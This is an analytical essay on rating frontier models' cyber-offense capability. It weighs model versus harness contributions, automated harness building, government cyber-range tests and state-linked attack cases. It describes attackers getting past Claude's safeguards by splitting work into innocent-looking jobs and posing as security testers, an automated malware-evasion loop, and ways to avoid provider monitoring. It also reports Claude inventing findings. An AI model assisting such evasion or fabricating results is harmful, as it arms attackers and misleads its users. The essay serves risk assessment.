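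The evidence has several weaknesses. XBOW sells the system and benefits from showing that it brings out hidden capabilities in a well-known model. It ran the benchmark internally and did not give the number of tasks or runs in its announcement. It also compared GPT-5 with Sonnet and Gemini, whereas OpenAI compared it with o3. XBOW's remark about o3 suggests that GPT-5 and o3 performed differently in the harness despite similar results without it, but the company published no o3 score to confirm this.

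XBOW's figures measure how much the new model added to the harness. To support the claim about "unleashing" GPT-5, they would have to measure how much the harness added to the model, but XBOW did not report how GPT-5 performed on its benchmark without the harness.

The results also don't show that GPT-5 should have been rated High. The older models were already breaking into live targets when run in the same harness, so if that ability was enough for High, they should have been rated High too. De Moor and Ziegler say they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment.

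Newer models have continued the trend. In *GPT-5.5*, Ziegler (2026) describes a benchmark of open-source applications, each frozen at a version with a known flaw. XBOW's agents missed 40% of the flaws with GPT-5, 18% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% with GPT-5.5. Ziegler does not say whether the harness stayed the same, so some of the improvement may be due to XBOW's engineers. The flaws were also already public, so some may have appeared in a newer model's training data.

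### Dividing the credit

Riegler and colleagues changed the harness around one model, and XBOW changed the model inside one harness. To divide the credit between model and harness, a tester needs all four combinations of two models and two harnesses. The success rates in this example are invented:

| | Plain harness | Engineered harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5% | 40% |
| Strong model | 20% | 80% |

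The move from the weak model in the plain harness to the strong model in the engineered one adds 75 percentage points. The model's share of that gain depends on which change comes first:

- **Model first:** the model adds 20 − 5 = 15 points, and the harness then adds 80 − 20 = 60.
- **Harness first:** the harness adds 40 − 5 = 35 points, and the model then adds 80 − 40 = 40.

Both calculations are correct. Averaging over the two orders gives the model 27.5 points and the harness 47.5. This average is the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain.

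The order matters because the engineered harness helps the strong model more than the weak one, by 60 points against 35. The difference is the interaction:

80 − 40 − 20 + 5 = 25

Of the 75 points, the stronger model adds 15 even in a plain harness, the engineered harness adds 35 even with a weak model, and the other 25 appear only when the two are combined. The Shapley value splits those 25 equally between the model and the harness. That may be fair, but it is a convention, and no further testing could show that 12.5 points is the engineers' true share.

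The size of the interaction depends on how one measures success. Percentage points are awkward to compare near 0% and 100%, so statisticians often use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the plain harness, the strong model has 4.75 times the weak model's odds (1 to 4, against 1 to 19). The engineered harness multiplies the weak model's odds by about 12.7. If the two effects multiplied, the strong model would succeed 76% of the time in the engineered harness. The invented figure is 80%, so there is almost no interaction when success is measured in odds.

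A risk assessor can avoid much of this difficulty by asking what would change if attackers obtained the strong model. If they already have the engineered harness, their success rate rises from 40% to 80%. If they have only a plain harness, it rises from 5% to 20% at first, and could reach 80% after they build a better one. The Shapley value of 27.5 points doesn't match any of these increases because it divides credit between the model and the harness.

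XBOW's results fill only the engineered column of such a table. If GPT-5 and the older models had scored the same in a plain harness, GPT-5's share of the total gain would be 0 points if the model were changed before the harness and 24 if it were changed after. Starace's comparison came closer to a full table, and its uneven gains suggest that the interaction between model and harness can be large, at least outside hacking.

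### What it means to have a capability

This arithmetic makes sense only if a score achieved in a harness can be attributed to the model, which depends on what it means for a model to have a capability.

Philosophers and linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A locksmith without her picks cannot open a locked door, but she still has the skill to pick the lock. A passer-by with the key can open the door without that skill. Similarly, a harness may let a model use an ability it already has, as the picks do, or it may make the result possible without that ability, as the key does.

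The simplest account of capability is too broad. On this account, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, including the prompt and the harness, so a model would count as able to write an exploit even when the harness had supplied a finished one. The account does fit how testers reason when they treat a failed plain test as weak evidence, since the model might succeed under better conditions.

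A stricter account adds a condition about trying. Philosophers have analysed ability this way since at least G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century: a person can do something if trying would lead to success. A model may not try in the human sense, but testers can ask whether its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. They can check by changing the task and seeing whether the output changes to match.

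Suppose a model reports that a function contains a buffer overflow. Testers could repair only the overflow and run the model again. If the model was examining the code, it should no longer report the overflow. It should still report the overflow if testers leave it in place and only rename the variables.

The stricter account excludes many cases in which the harness supplies the answer. Riegler and colleagues' early pipeline, which took flaw categories from comments in the code, would fail the test if someone deleted the comments. Their small model also looks incapable by this standard, since inputs full of placeholder text depend little on the program under attack. GPT-5 does better inside XBOW's system, which uses separate software to check each exploit before reporting it, although GPT-5 sometimes got false findings past these checks in one class of web attack.

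Both accounts require reliable success, but that requirement must be applied carefully when the capability is dangerous. Irregular found that GPT-5 could carry out sophisticated attacks, but not reliably. A harness that runs such a model many times and discards the failures can turn occasional success into frequent success. Whether the model counts as having the ability then depends on the success rate required. That rate has to come from the threat model, because only some targets allow retries.

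Testers usually treat the model's architecture and parameters as the model, and everything around them as test conditions. People who credit the engineers could instead count an elaborate harness as part of a new model, and say that the engineered performance belongs to that model and not to the one the developer released. This relabelling would make their argument tidier, but an attacker could still build the same system from the released model.

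### Whether a harness reveals an ability or supplies one

Research on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) suggests a way to distinguish skill the model already had from skill added later, by measuring how much information it takes to bring the skill out. If a tiny amount is enough, the model probably had most of the skill already.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, compared models before and after full fine-tuning on a task, then tried to close the performance gap by training only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the gap, and training a few thousand to tens of thousands closed 95%. Modern models have billions of parameters, so such a small change can hardly contain the whole skill and more plausibly gives access to something the model had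 already learned.

A later paper turns this idea into a formal measure. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the fact that a model's predictions can compress data. A correct answer that the model expected takes few bits to encode, and a surprising one takes many. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ*)

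The sum runs over n training examples. Each term is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, using the model as it stood just before training on that example. L(θ*) is the average number of bits per answer that the finished model needs on new examples. The difference estimates how much useful information the model absorbed from training.

In an invented example, two models each need 5 bits per answer before training and 1 bit afterwards, and each trains on 100 examples. The first drops to 1 bit after a single example, so it uses 5 + 99 = 104 bits in total and its EDL is 104 − 100 = 4 bits. The second improves evenly, averaging 3 bits per answer, so its EDL is 300 − 100 = 200 bits. The models score the same before and after training, but their EDLs differ because the first probably already had the ability, while the second had to learn it.

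Donoway and colleagues explain the fast case with a simple model of learning. If a learner already knows several rules but is unsure which one applies, one well-chosen example can show which it is. Teaching the learner something new can take much longer. If a skill consists of 100 separate concepts and each example illustrates one at random, the learner needs about 520 examples on average to see them all.

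*Bits That Count* (2026) supports the distinction with experiments in which eliciting an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. A single example was sometimes enough to elicit a skill. The tasks the paper lists include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, but not hacking.

Applying this to harnesses takes some care, because fine-tuning writes information into the model's parameters, while a harness leaves them unchanged and keeps its information in prompts, code and tools. The comparable question is how much information the harness contains about the particular target. An instruction to keep notes and recheck findings contains none about where a flaw lies, but a text pattern that someone refined against nine known flaws contains a great deal. Code length is a poor guide, since a fuzzer may run to many thousands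 of lines without containing any information about the target, while a line number gives a flaw's location in a few characters.

The time engineers spent is an equally poor guide to how much of the result belongs to the model, so lengthy expert work is weak evidence that the result is the experts' achievement. Specialists might spend six months discovering that a model does far better when it receives its results in a different format. They would have spent those months searching, and the change itself could be a page of code that brings out an ability the model already had. A colleague who knew the target could write a list of hints in an afternoon and supply most of the answer.

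Most engineered systems probably both help a model use the skill it has and add abilities it lacks. XBOW's model-friendly tools seem mainly to help the model use its own skill, while its coordinator, which the company built partly from its own security expertise, may supply strategy that the model would not have devised. A fuzzer works faster than any model could by itself, but a model that can decide when to use one, set it up and interpret the crashes is showing its own skill, much as a human expert would.

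Testers can get a better idea of how much the model contributes by running the same harness with several models on targets that the harness's builders never saw. If a much weaker model does equally well, the harness is supplying most of the result. If the scores vary with the model, the model's own abilities matter, even if it could not have used them without expert help. XBOW's live attacks came fairly close to this test, and their success depended heavily on the model. Riegler and colleagues' pipeline has not yet been tested on an unfamiliar program or with a second model.

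## How long expert engineering stays scarce

Even if a model does much of the work inside an engineered system, a developer could leave that system's performance out of the rating on the grounds that few attackers would ever be able to build one. That argument holds only if the expertise stays scarce for as long as people use the model. It fails if attackers can copy a finished harness, have a model build one, or switch to a newer model that doesn't need one. Researchers have shown each of these to some degree, but the evidence is much stronger for software that an attacker can download and test at leisure than for defended networks.

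### Building a harness once and using it many times

A harness is ordinary software, so its builders pay for it once and can then use it as often as they like. If F is the cost of building it, r the cost of running one attack and N the number of attacks, then

average cost per attack = F / N + r

Suppose a team spends $1.2 million building a harness and $200 on computing for each attack (both figures are invented). The average cost per attack is $120,200 over ten attacks and $320 over ten thousand. Someone who gets a copy of the harness doesn't pay to develop it, so even their first attack costs only $200.

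A large F can also lower r. *HarnessFlow* (2026) describes software that designs harnesses automatically, and treats the search for a design as a one-time cost spread over later use. On average, the harnesses the software found were cheaper to run than every hand-engineered harness in the comparison.

Defenders already reuse each other's harnesses. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel Labs, on the code of a production service whose flaws nobody had yet published. DeepSec picks out suspicious files with simple rules, has a model investigate them, and then has the model recheck its findings in a separate session. They confirmed 265 distinct security flaws using 24 combinations of model and agent software. Even with DeepSec, they still had to write software that merged duplicate reports, and to set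 up an independent review and a test of whether each flaw was real.

A copied harness also needs adapting to new models and targets. Galea Curmi and Wilde found no single recipe that suited every model, and XBOW found early on that some new models made its system worse. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one target program's need for disk space probably disabled two of the systems. Information in a harness about particular flaws loses value as vendors patch them, while general methods, such as checking each finding before reporting it, stay useful much longer.

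If adapting the harness to each new target costs a, the average cost per target becomes F / N + a + r. With a at $5,000, the person with the free copy still pays $5,200 per target. Publishing a harness therefore removes the barrier only where a is small, as it probably is for scanning one more open-source program. Adapting the harness to a corporate network with unfamiliar defences may require an expert each time.

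The best harnesses may also be hard to obtain. Companies such as AISLE and XBOW have commercial reasons to keep their code private, so an attacker would have to steal it or rebuild it from public descriptions.

### Having a model build the harness

Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*, automated much of that rebuilding. Their system, AgentFlow, describes a whole harness in one small formal language that specifies the agents, their prompts and tools, how information passes between them, and how they coordinate. A single edit can therefore rewrite a prompt, add an agent or change the order of work. Earlier automatic methods each searched only a narrow range of possible harness designs.

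AgentFlow runs a harness on the target, finds which part of the harness caused a failure, rewrites that part and tries again. Earlier methods mostly used only the pass or fail result of each attempt, while AgentFlow also reads signals from the target program as it runs to help locate the problem. For example, if an input never reached the suspect function, the agent that writes inputs may need better instructions. If the input reached the function and nothing happened, the agent that chose the function may have been wrong.

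The researchers first tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench-2, the set of command-line tasks on which scores had the 20% to 80% spread that Riegler and colleagues cite. AgentFlow reached 84.3%, the highest score on the public leaderboard at the time. That was only about four points above the best existing harness, but an attacker with a mediocre harness would gain far more by running the search.

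They then used AgentFlow with Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download, to search Google Chrome for vulnerabilities. The search ran for seven days on 192 GPUs and found ten zero-days, all of which Google confirmed. Two were critical sandbox escapes, which let an attacker break out of the isolation that normally confines a web page.

Seven days on 192 GPUs is 32,256 GPU-hours. Wei and colleagues' budget implies a price of about $4.50 per GPU-hour, which would put the total at about $145,000, though the chips may not have been comparable. A well-funded criminal group could afford that, and it is probably less than a team of specialists would cost for a year. The model ran on the researchers' own machines, so no developer could have refused the requests.

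The result is limited evidence that machines can replace the engineers. Measuring how much the harness contributed to the ten zero-days would require running Kimi K2.5 in a plain harness with the same amount of computing. Experts also had to design AgentFlow, although others can now copy the idea. Most importantly, the method suits targets whose source code is available, because the attacker can then build the program and observe its internal behavior. Someone attacking a company's network from outside gets far less feedback, and each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

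Later projects have made this kind of engineering cheaper. *AGL-SKILL* (2026) gives a strong model $5, $10 or $25 to improve an agent that runs on the weaker GPT-5.4 mini. The strong model can edit the agent's prompts, code and tools, and it decides when to test the changes. A separate evaluator scores the finished agent on tasks that weren't used to improve it. *HarnessPro* (2026) uses records of past runs to revise an entire harness, including its rules for checking results, and offers light, medium and heavy versions at different prices.

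HarnessFlow keeps a tree of harnesses, each a revision of its parent, and runs more tests on branches that look promising. Across six benchmarks, it raised the average score by 10.89 percentage points over the unmodified agent and 3.95 points over an earlier automatic method. These gains are useful but much smaller than the one Booz Allen reported for Sonnet.

These methods still depend on a strong model to do the engineering. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), an optimiser divides its budget between analysing failures and testing possible fixes. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash as the optimiser allowed more rounds of improvement, but the diagnoses and the final harnesses were worse. An attacker might get around this by having a strong commercial model improve the harness and then running a weaker open model inside it. The commercial model would have to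 comply, and a developer that monitors for hacking could watch for such requests.

Automatic improvement also needs a reliable way to tell success from failure. HarnessFlow works only on tasks that software can grade. Many hacking tasks qualify because software can check for a captured flag or a crash, but models are poor judges of their own exploits. *Ulysses* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand-built harness that deals with this problem in web applications. The harness accepts an exploit only when its effects show up independently of the model's account. It proved 10 of 25 known flaws exploitable and produced four proofs that nobody had reported before. Specialists were still building such a harness by hand in October 2026, which suggests that automation had not yet made them redundant.

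### What stronger models can do in a simple set-up

AISI has tested successive models on simulated corporate networks, which it calls cyber ranges. *The Last Ones* is the 32-step attack mentioned earlier, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Cooling Tower* simulates a site with industrial control systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the first tests of that model, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds tests of GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. The hardest range appeared in December, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

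| | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, spring 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Vulnerabilities planted in a chain; initial access given | No planted route; a router error gave extra access |
| Harness | An agent with network access and an instruction to attack | An agent on a Linux machine with hacking tools, given only the objective |
| Computing | Up to 100 million tokens (word fragments) per run | Median for GPT-6.2 Astra: 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours, $168. Median for GPT-6 Astra: 42.6 hours, $429 |
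| Full successes | The Last Ones: Mythos Preview 3 of 10, its later version 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10. Cooling Tower: later Mythos Preview 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |
| Missing defences | Active defenders, defensive tools, any penalty for setting off alarms | Active defenders, incident response, Windows' Credential Guard, recent patches |

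None of these tests appears to have used an engineered system. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI gave the models in Zero Energy no method to follow and said that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

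Zero Energy was a much harder target than the spring networks. It had three separate administrative domains, endpoint protection, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for privileged work. The models had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's main administrator. Both Astra models studied the network's protocols, formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

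The tool-building bears on how scarce expert engineering is, because in an engineered system specialists decide in advance what tools the model will need. The Astra models did some of that work during the attack, at a median cost of a few hundred dollars. If AISI is right that such abilities increasingly come as a by-product of better programming and autonomy, neither model needed training aimed at hacking to do this. AISI made that point about GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

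The test was still easier than breaking into a well-run company. The router error let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first compromising the outer machines. Nobody was monitoring for intrusions, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't establish a perfect success rate, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time.

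GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. If so, Astra already had some of what engineers could have added to Sol. Testing this would require running Sol in an engineered system on the same network.

Agents have also succeeded at source-code work without a specialist harness. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) ran coding agents on browser engines and other large programs, telling them only what type of flaw to look for and which files to review. The runs unexpectedly found two zero-days in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The researchers developed one into an exploit that ran their own code, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty for it. AgentFlow had found more flaws in Chrome, but it used a large automated search. The SEC-bench Pro agents had more help knowing where to look, so the comparison is only suggestive.

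### Whether the gap closes or moves

On any fixed set of tasks, the gap has to close eventually. Because no harness can succeed more than 100% of the time,

gap ≤ 1 − S(m, plain harness, c, T)

If GPT-6.2 Astra really solves Zero Energy every time, an engineered harness can only make the attack faster or cheaper, though possibly by a lot. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the median.

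Galea Curmi and Wilde found the gap shrinking on real code, where there was no known maximum score. They compared a minimal prompt with an engineered one that also included a map of how the program's functions connect. The change raised the severity-weighted number of flaws found by these amounts:

| Model | Gain |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (small, open) | 86% |
| GLM-5.1 (mid-tier, open) | 36% |
| Composer-2.5 (strong, low-cost) | 20% |
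| GPT-5.5 (frontier) | 2% |

The 2% is within normal variation between runs, although GPT-5.5 made fewer false reports with the extra material. The researchers suggest that the strongest model may already have worked out the information in the map for itself. This is fairly direct evidence that stronger models need less help, but it covers four models and a modest amount of engineering, so months of specialist work might still have helped GPT-5.5.

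Other evidence points the opposite way. AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, and *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* reports that less capable models are harder to improve. XBOW's harness also helped GPT-5 more than it helped several earlier models. The two sets of findings can both hold if some parts of a harness become less useful as models improve while others become more useful. For example, a strong model has less need for a map of the code, because it can find that information unaided, but it gains more from a harness that keeps it working productively for days, because it can make use of the time.

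The gap also seems to be moving to harder tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports perfect average scores on individual network attack and vulnerability research challenges, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion (avoiding detection), the two models scored almost the same, at 52% and 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI did describe Zero Energy as hardened, but it had no defenders, which may explain some of the difference.

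Models also have room to improve at exploiting newly discovered flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older test may have been easier, or the model may have seen some of its answers in training. Either way, an attacker trying to exploit new flaws or stay hidden in a monitored network would still have good reason to hire specialists.

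### What a rating should assume about the months after release

The harnesses around a model can improve while its weights stay the same, so a rating has to cover more than what attackers could build on release day. When a new model comes out, attackers can put it into a harness they already have, as XBOW did with GPT-5. An attacker's first good system takes a long time to build, but adapting it to each later model takes much less.

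A developer should probably assume that today's best specialist harness for finding and exploiting flaws in software that attackers can download will have a cheap equivalent within a year, perhaps within a few months. AgentFlow's search took a week, and this kind of work provides the feedback that automated engineering needs. This estimate is a judgement because nobody has measured how quickly public harnesses catch up with leading private ones.

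Expert engineering may stay scarce for longer in attacks on monitored networks. An attacker can rehearse on a replica, but a security team's reactions are hard to replicate, and evasion barely improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Even so, developers should be wary of assuming this scarcity will last for years. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

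How far ahead a developer has to anticipate better harnesses depends partly on how it releases the model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can tighten access and reopen the rating when a better harness appears. It can't recall published weights, so the original rating for an open-weight model has to allow for harnesses that people build later.

A rating only needs to consider the harnesses attackers might build before they can get an equally capable model elsewhere. After that, the rated model gives them little uplift, however good their harness is. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's finding that open models trailed the frontier by about four months, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025, though the lag was about seven months on The Last Ones. The open models were also cheaper to run. A 100-million-token attempt at a cyber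 range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

If lags like these continue, the period that matters most for a leading closed model is roughly its first four to ten months. The period could be longer, because AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Four to ten months is still enough time for attackers to adapt an existing harness or run an automated search, so a rating based only on plain tools would be out of date for much of the period it is meant to cover.

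## Which attackers the rating should assume

The engineering that a capable, well-funded group could do matters to a rating only if the rating's threat model includes such groups. People who want engineered performance to count usually have state attackers in mind.

### The argument from state attackers

Their argument has three steps:

1. The threat model behind the rating includes state attackers.
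2. State attackers can build the best available system around a model, and would do so.
3. A rating should reflect what the attackers in its threat model could get from the model.

Together these imply that the rating should count what the model does inside the best engineered system, whoever deserves the credit.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in quite this form. Booz Allen comes close to the conclusion, since it wants evaluators to assess a model together with its harness. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) give the second step some support in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study of accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking. They expect the harness to increasingly separate the most dangerous attackers from the rest, but they were ranking attackers and did not discuss how to rate models.

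Developers have some choice about whether to include states in a threat model, and most frameworks have concentrated on attackers with little skill. That choice is narrower when the harm being rated is a catastrophe, as it is at OpenAI's Critical level, because a threat model without states would leave out the groups best equipped to cause one.

States also have reason to hold back, because a cyberattack that killed thousands of people could start a war. The state operations that investigators have described in most detail were espionage. They are good evidence of the tools state groups build, but weak evidence that a state would use those tools to cause a catastrophe. A developer could reasonably treat such an attack as unlikely, but leaving states out of the rating altogether is harder to justify, since a model may still be in use when a conflict begins.

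### What "well-resourced" means

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND sorted hacking operations into five classes of operational capacity (OC). Each class describes the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with broad security skills | Several days | $1,000 |
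| OC2: professional opportunists | One such person, with some hacking infrastructure | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions | A year | $10 million |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion |

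Suppose an engineered system takes six specialists six months to build, or three person-years of work. That is 3% of the labour in an OC4 operation, which has 100 person-years. An OC3 operation that lasts four months has only 3.3 person-years, so building the system would use nearly all of its labour. OC3 groups are therefore unlikely to build an engineered system for one operation, though they could spread the work over several, or pay roughly $145,000 for an automated search like AgentFlow's.

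The term "state attacker" covers more than one of these classes. In August 2026, the FBI traced break-ins across every branch of the US federal government to a private company in China that sold the stolen information to Chinese intelligence services, according to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026). Such a contractor may have far less staff and money than an intelligence agency. The budget limit for OC5 is 1,000 times the limit for OC3, so a threat model that mentions only "state attackers" doesn't specify how much engineering to assume.

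Being able to build an engineered system is also different from having a reason to. Engineering pays for itself when

N × Δp × V > F

where N is the number of targets, Δp is the increase in the chance of success against each, V is what a success is worth to the attacker, and F is the cost of the harness. With 20 targets and an increase of 5 percentage points, the attacker can expect one extra success. At the invented price of $1.2 million used earlier, the harness is worth building if that success is worth more than $1.2 million.

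If a cheap tool already breaks into the target, Δp is close to zero and a sensible agency will use it. The second step of the argument is therefore too strong. A state would probably build a system only as good as its targets required, which may be much weaker than the best one available.

### What state groups have built

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

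An operator started each attack by entering a target. The group's software then divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning for services or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to copies of Claude running in Claude Code. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. The software tracked progress, moved the attack between phases, and combined results from sessions that lasted several days. People approved the main steps, such as exploiting a flaw or deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

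Nearly all the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's engineers mainly connected these tools to Claude so that the model could run commands on an attack machine, control a browser, analyse code and confirm that an exploit had worked. This hacking harness sounds more like something a capable team could build fairly quickly than a year-long project like AISLE's, though Anthropic does not report how long the group took to build it.

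The group had clearly not built the best possible system. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. A better harness would have caught more of these errors automatically.

Guru and colleagues later compared this group with the other banned accounts. They examined 832 accounts from March 2025 to March 2026 and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The Chinese group scored 100. It had used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of attack methods, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had used about as many. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because its harness let Claude chain those techniques and act on them.

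That conclusion rests on a single group. The score also counts the model's contribution, which in itself raises the score of an attacker that hands most of an operation to a model. Still, the comparison supports the idea that a good harness can make familiar techniques more dangerous.

Attackers in Taiwan in July 2026 relied even more on public software. The Israeli security company Dream found an archive of their working files, and Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* summarises Dream's analysis. The attackers had combined two open-source agent projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, and added decision-making software that coordinated up to eight agents at once. Over four days, the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

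The agents used ordinary methods, guessing passwords based on employee numbers and exploiting badly configured login systems. Their harness also searched sample code for unknown flaws, but none of its findings led to a confirmed exploit, according to a security specialist quoted in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*. The custom part of the system therefore seems to have made the attack faster and more persistent without giving the attackers any new way in.

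The link to the Chinese state is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that overseas attackers had combined manual work with AI agents, but that the ministry did not name China. Only Dream has published an analysis of who was responsible. Tenable thinks a contractor close to the state, or a patriotic hacker, is slightly more likely to be responsible than the state itself.

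The security company Hunt.io describes a similar attack from the same month in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*. This operator also ran Hermes, but had scripts containing stolen passwords for the ministry's systems and a previously unreported program for keeping access to infected machines. Paganini reports, in an article of the same title, that the investigators had only low-to-medium confidence that the operator spoke Chinese or knew the language intimately. In this attack, the custom engineering went into reaching one target and would be of little use against others.

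By late 2026, groups with firmer state links were using a harness someone else had built. A Chinese engineer released Artex that summer as a tool for defenders. It has no model of its own and connects to outside ones. It typically tries exploits for known flaws that the target has not yet patched. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US officials believe hackers tied to China most likely used it to breach systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that Beijing routinely denies such allegations. It is unclear how serious the breaches were.

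Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists several other users, including the Chinese group Salt Typhoon and the North Korean group Onyx Sleet, and describes them as speeding up work they already did. These groups could probably have written a similar tool. They seem to have used the public one because it was available and good enough for targets with unpatched flaws, as we would expect from the cost comparison.

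A Russian group did far more engineering of its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage against Ukrainian and other European governments by a group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard. The group had two families of Windows malware, a kit for attacking phones, a phishing platform and a console for managing hijacked accounts. It used AI to automate much of the work, from registering web addresses to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

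The group's most significant piece of engineering was a loop for avoiding detection. AI agents checked whether security products recognised the malware. When one did, the agents changed the malware, rebuilt it and tested it again until it went undetected. People stepped in mainly to improve the instructions for these workflows.

This bears on the expectation that expert engineering will stay scarce longest where attackers must avoid detection. An attacker can test malware against a security product in private and get a clear result each time, so this part of evasion suits automation. The loop does not solve the separate problem of avoiding human analysts watching a live network.

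### What the known cases leave out

Of these operations, only the Russian one shows signs of sustained custom engineering across a whole campaign. The others relied mostly on public tools, with custom work limited to coordination or to a particular target. State groups may build engineered systems more often than these cases suggest, because investigators tend to find the operations that are easiest to detect.

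Anthropic can see only the use of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The Thai operation became known because the attackers left their files in open directories on a server, and Dream found the Taiwanese archive online. A careful group running an open model on its own machines would leave much less evidence.

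An invented example shows how misleading the sample could be. Suppose investigators notice half of all careless operations, which use crude systems, and one in fifty careful ones, which use elaborate systems. If state groups ran ten of each, investigators would find five careless operations on average and would have an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of finding no careful ones. Finding five crude systems and no elaborate ones is therefore weak evidence that elaborate ones don't exist, though it isn't evidence that they do.

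Monitoring of commercial models also makes the second step harder. Someone who spent months tuning a hacking harness around a hosted model would generate months of suspicious requests, and Anthropic says the Chinese campaign's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Attackers could avoid this by tuning the harness with an open model and switching to the stronger hosted model at the end, though the harness might not work as well with the new model.

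A state might also steal a model's weights and run the model without monitoring. AsiaOne, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that RAND made the assessments behind the report without access to its systems. Even if no one steals the weights, monitoring does not reduce the capability that the rating measures, because it is a safeguard.

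The evidence supports a weaker version of the second step. State groups adopt AI harnesses quickly and can afford to build better ones, and at least one has invested heavily in automation. There is no public evidence that a state has built the best available system around a frontier model. That is less reassuring than it seems, because nobody has documented a state attack on the kind of hardened target that would make such a system worth building.

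### Why a state may need little help

The third step may be wrong to assume that whatever a state can do with a model, it can do because of the model. A state that can assign specialists to work on a harness for six months could assign the same people to hacking. OC5 institutions already have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, so they may learn very little from a model that performs like a good human hacker. Their engineered system could then score very highly while adding almost nothing to what they can already do.

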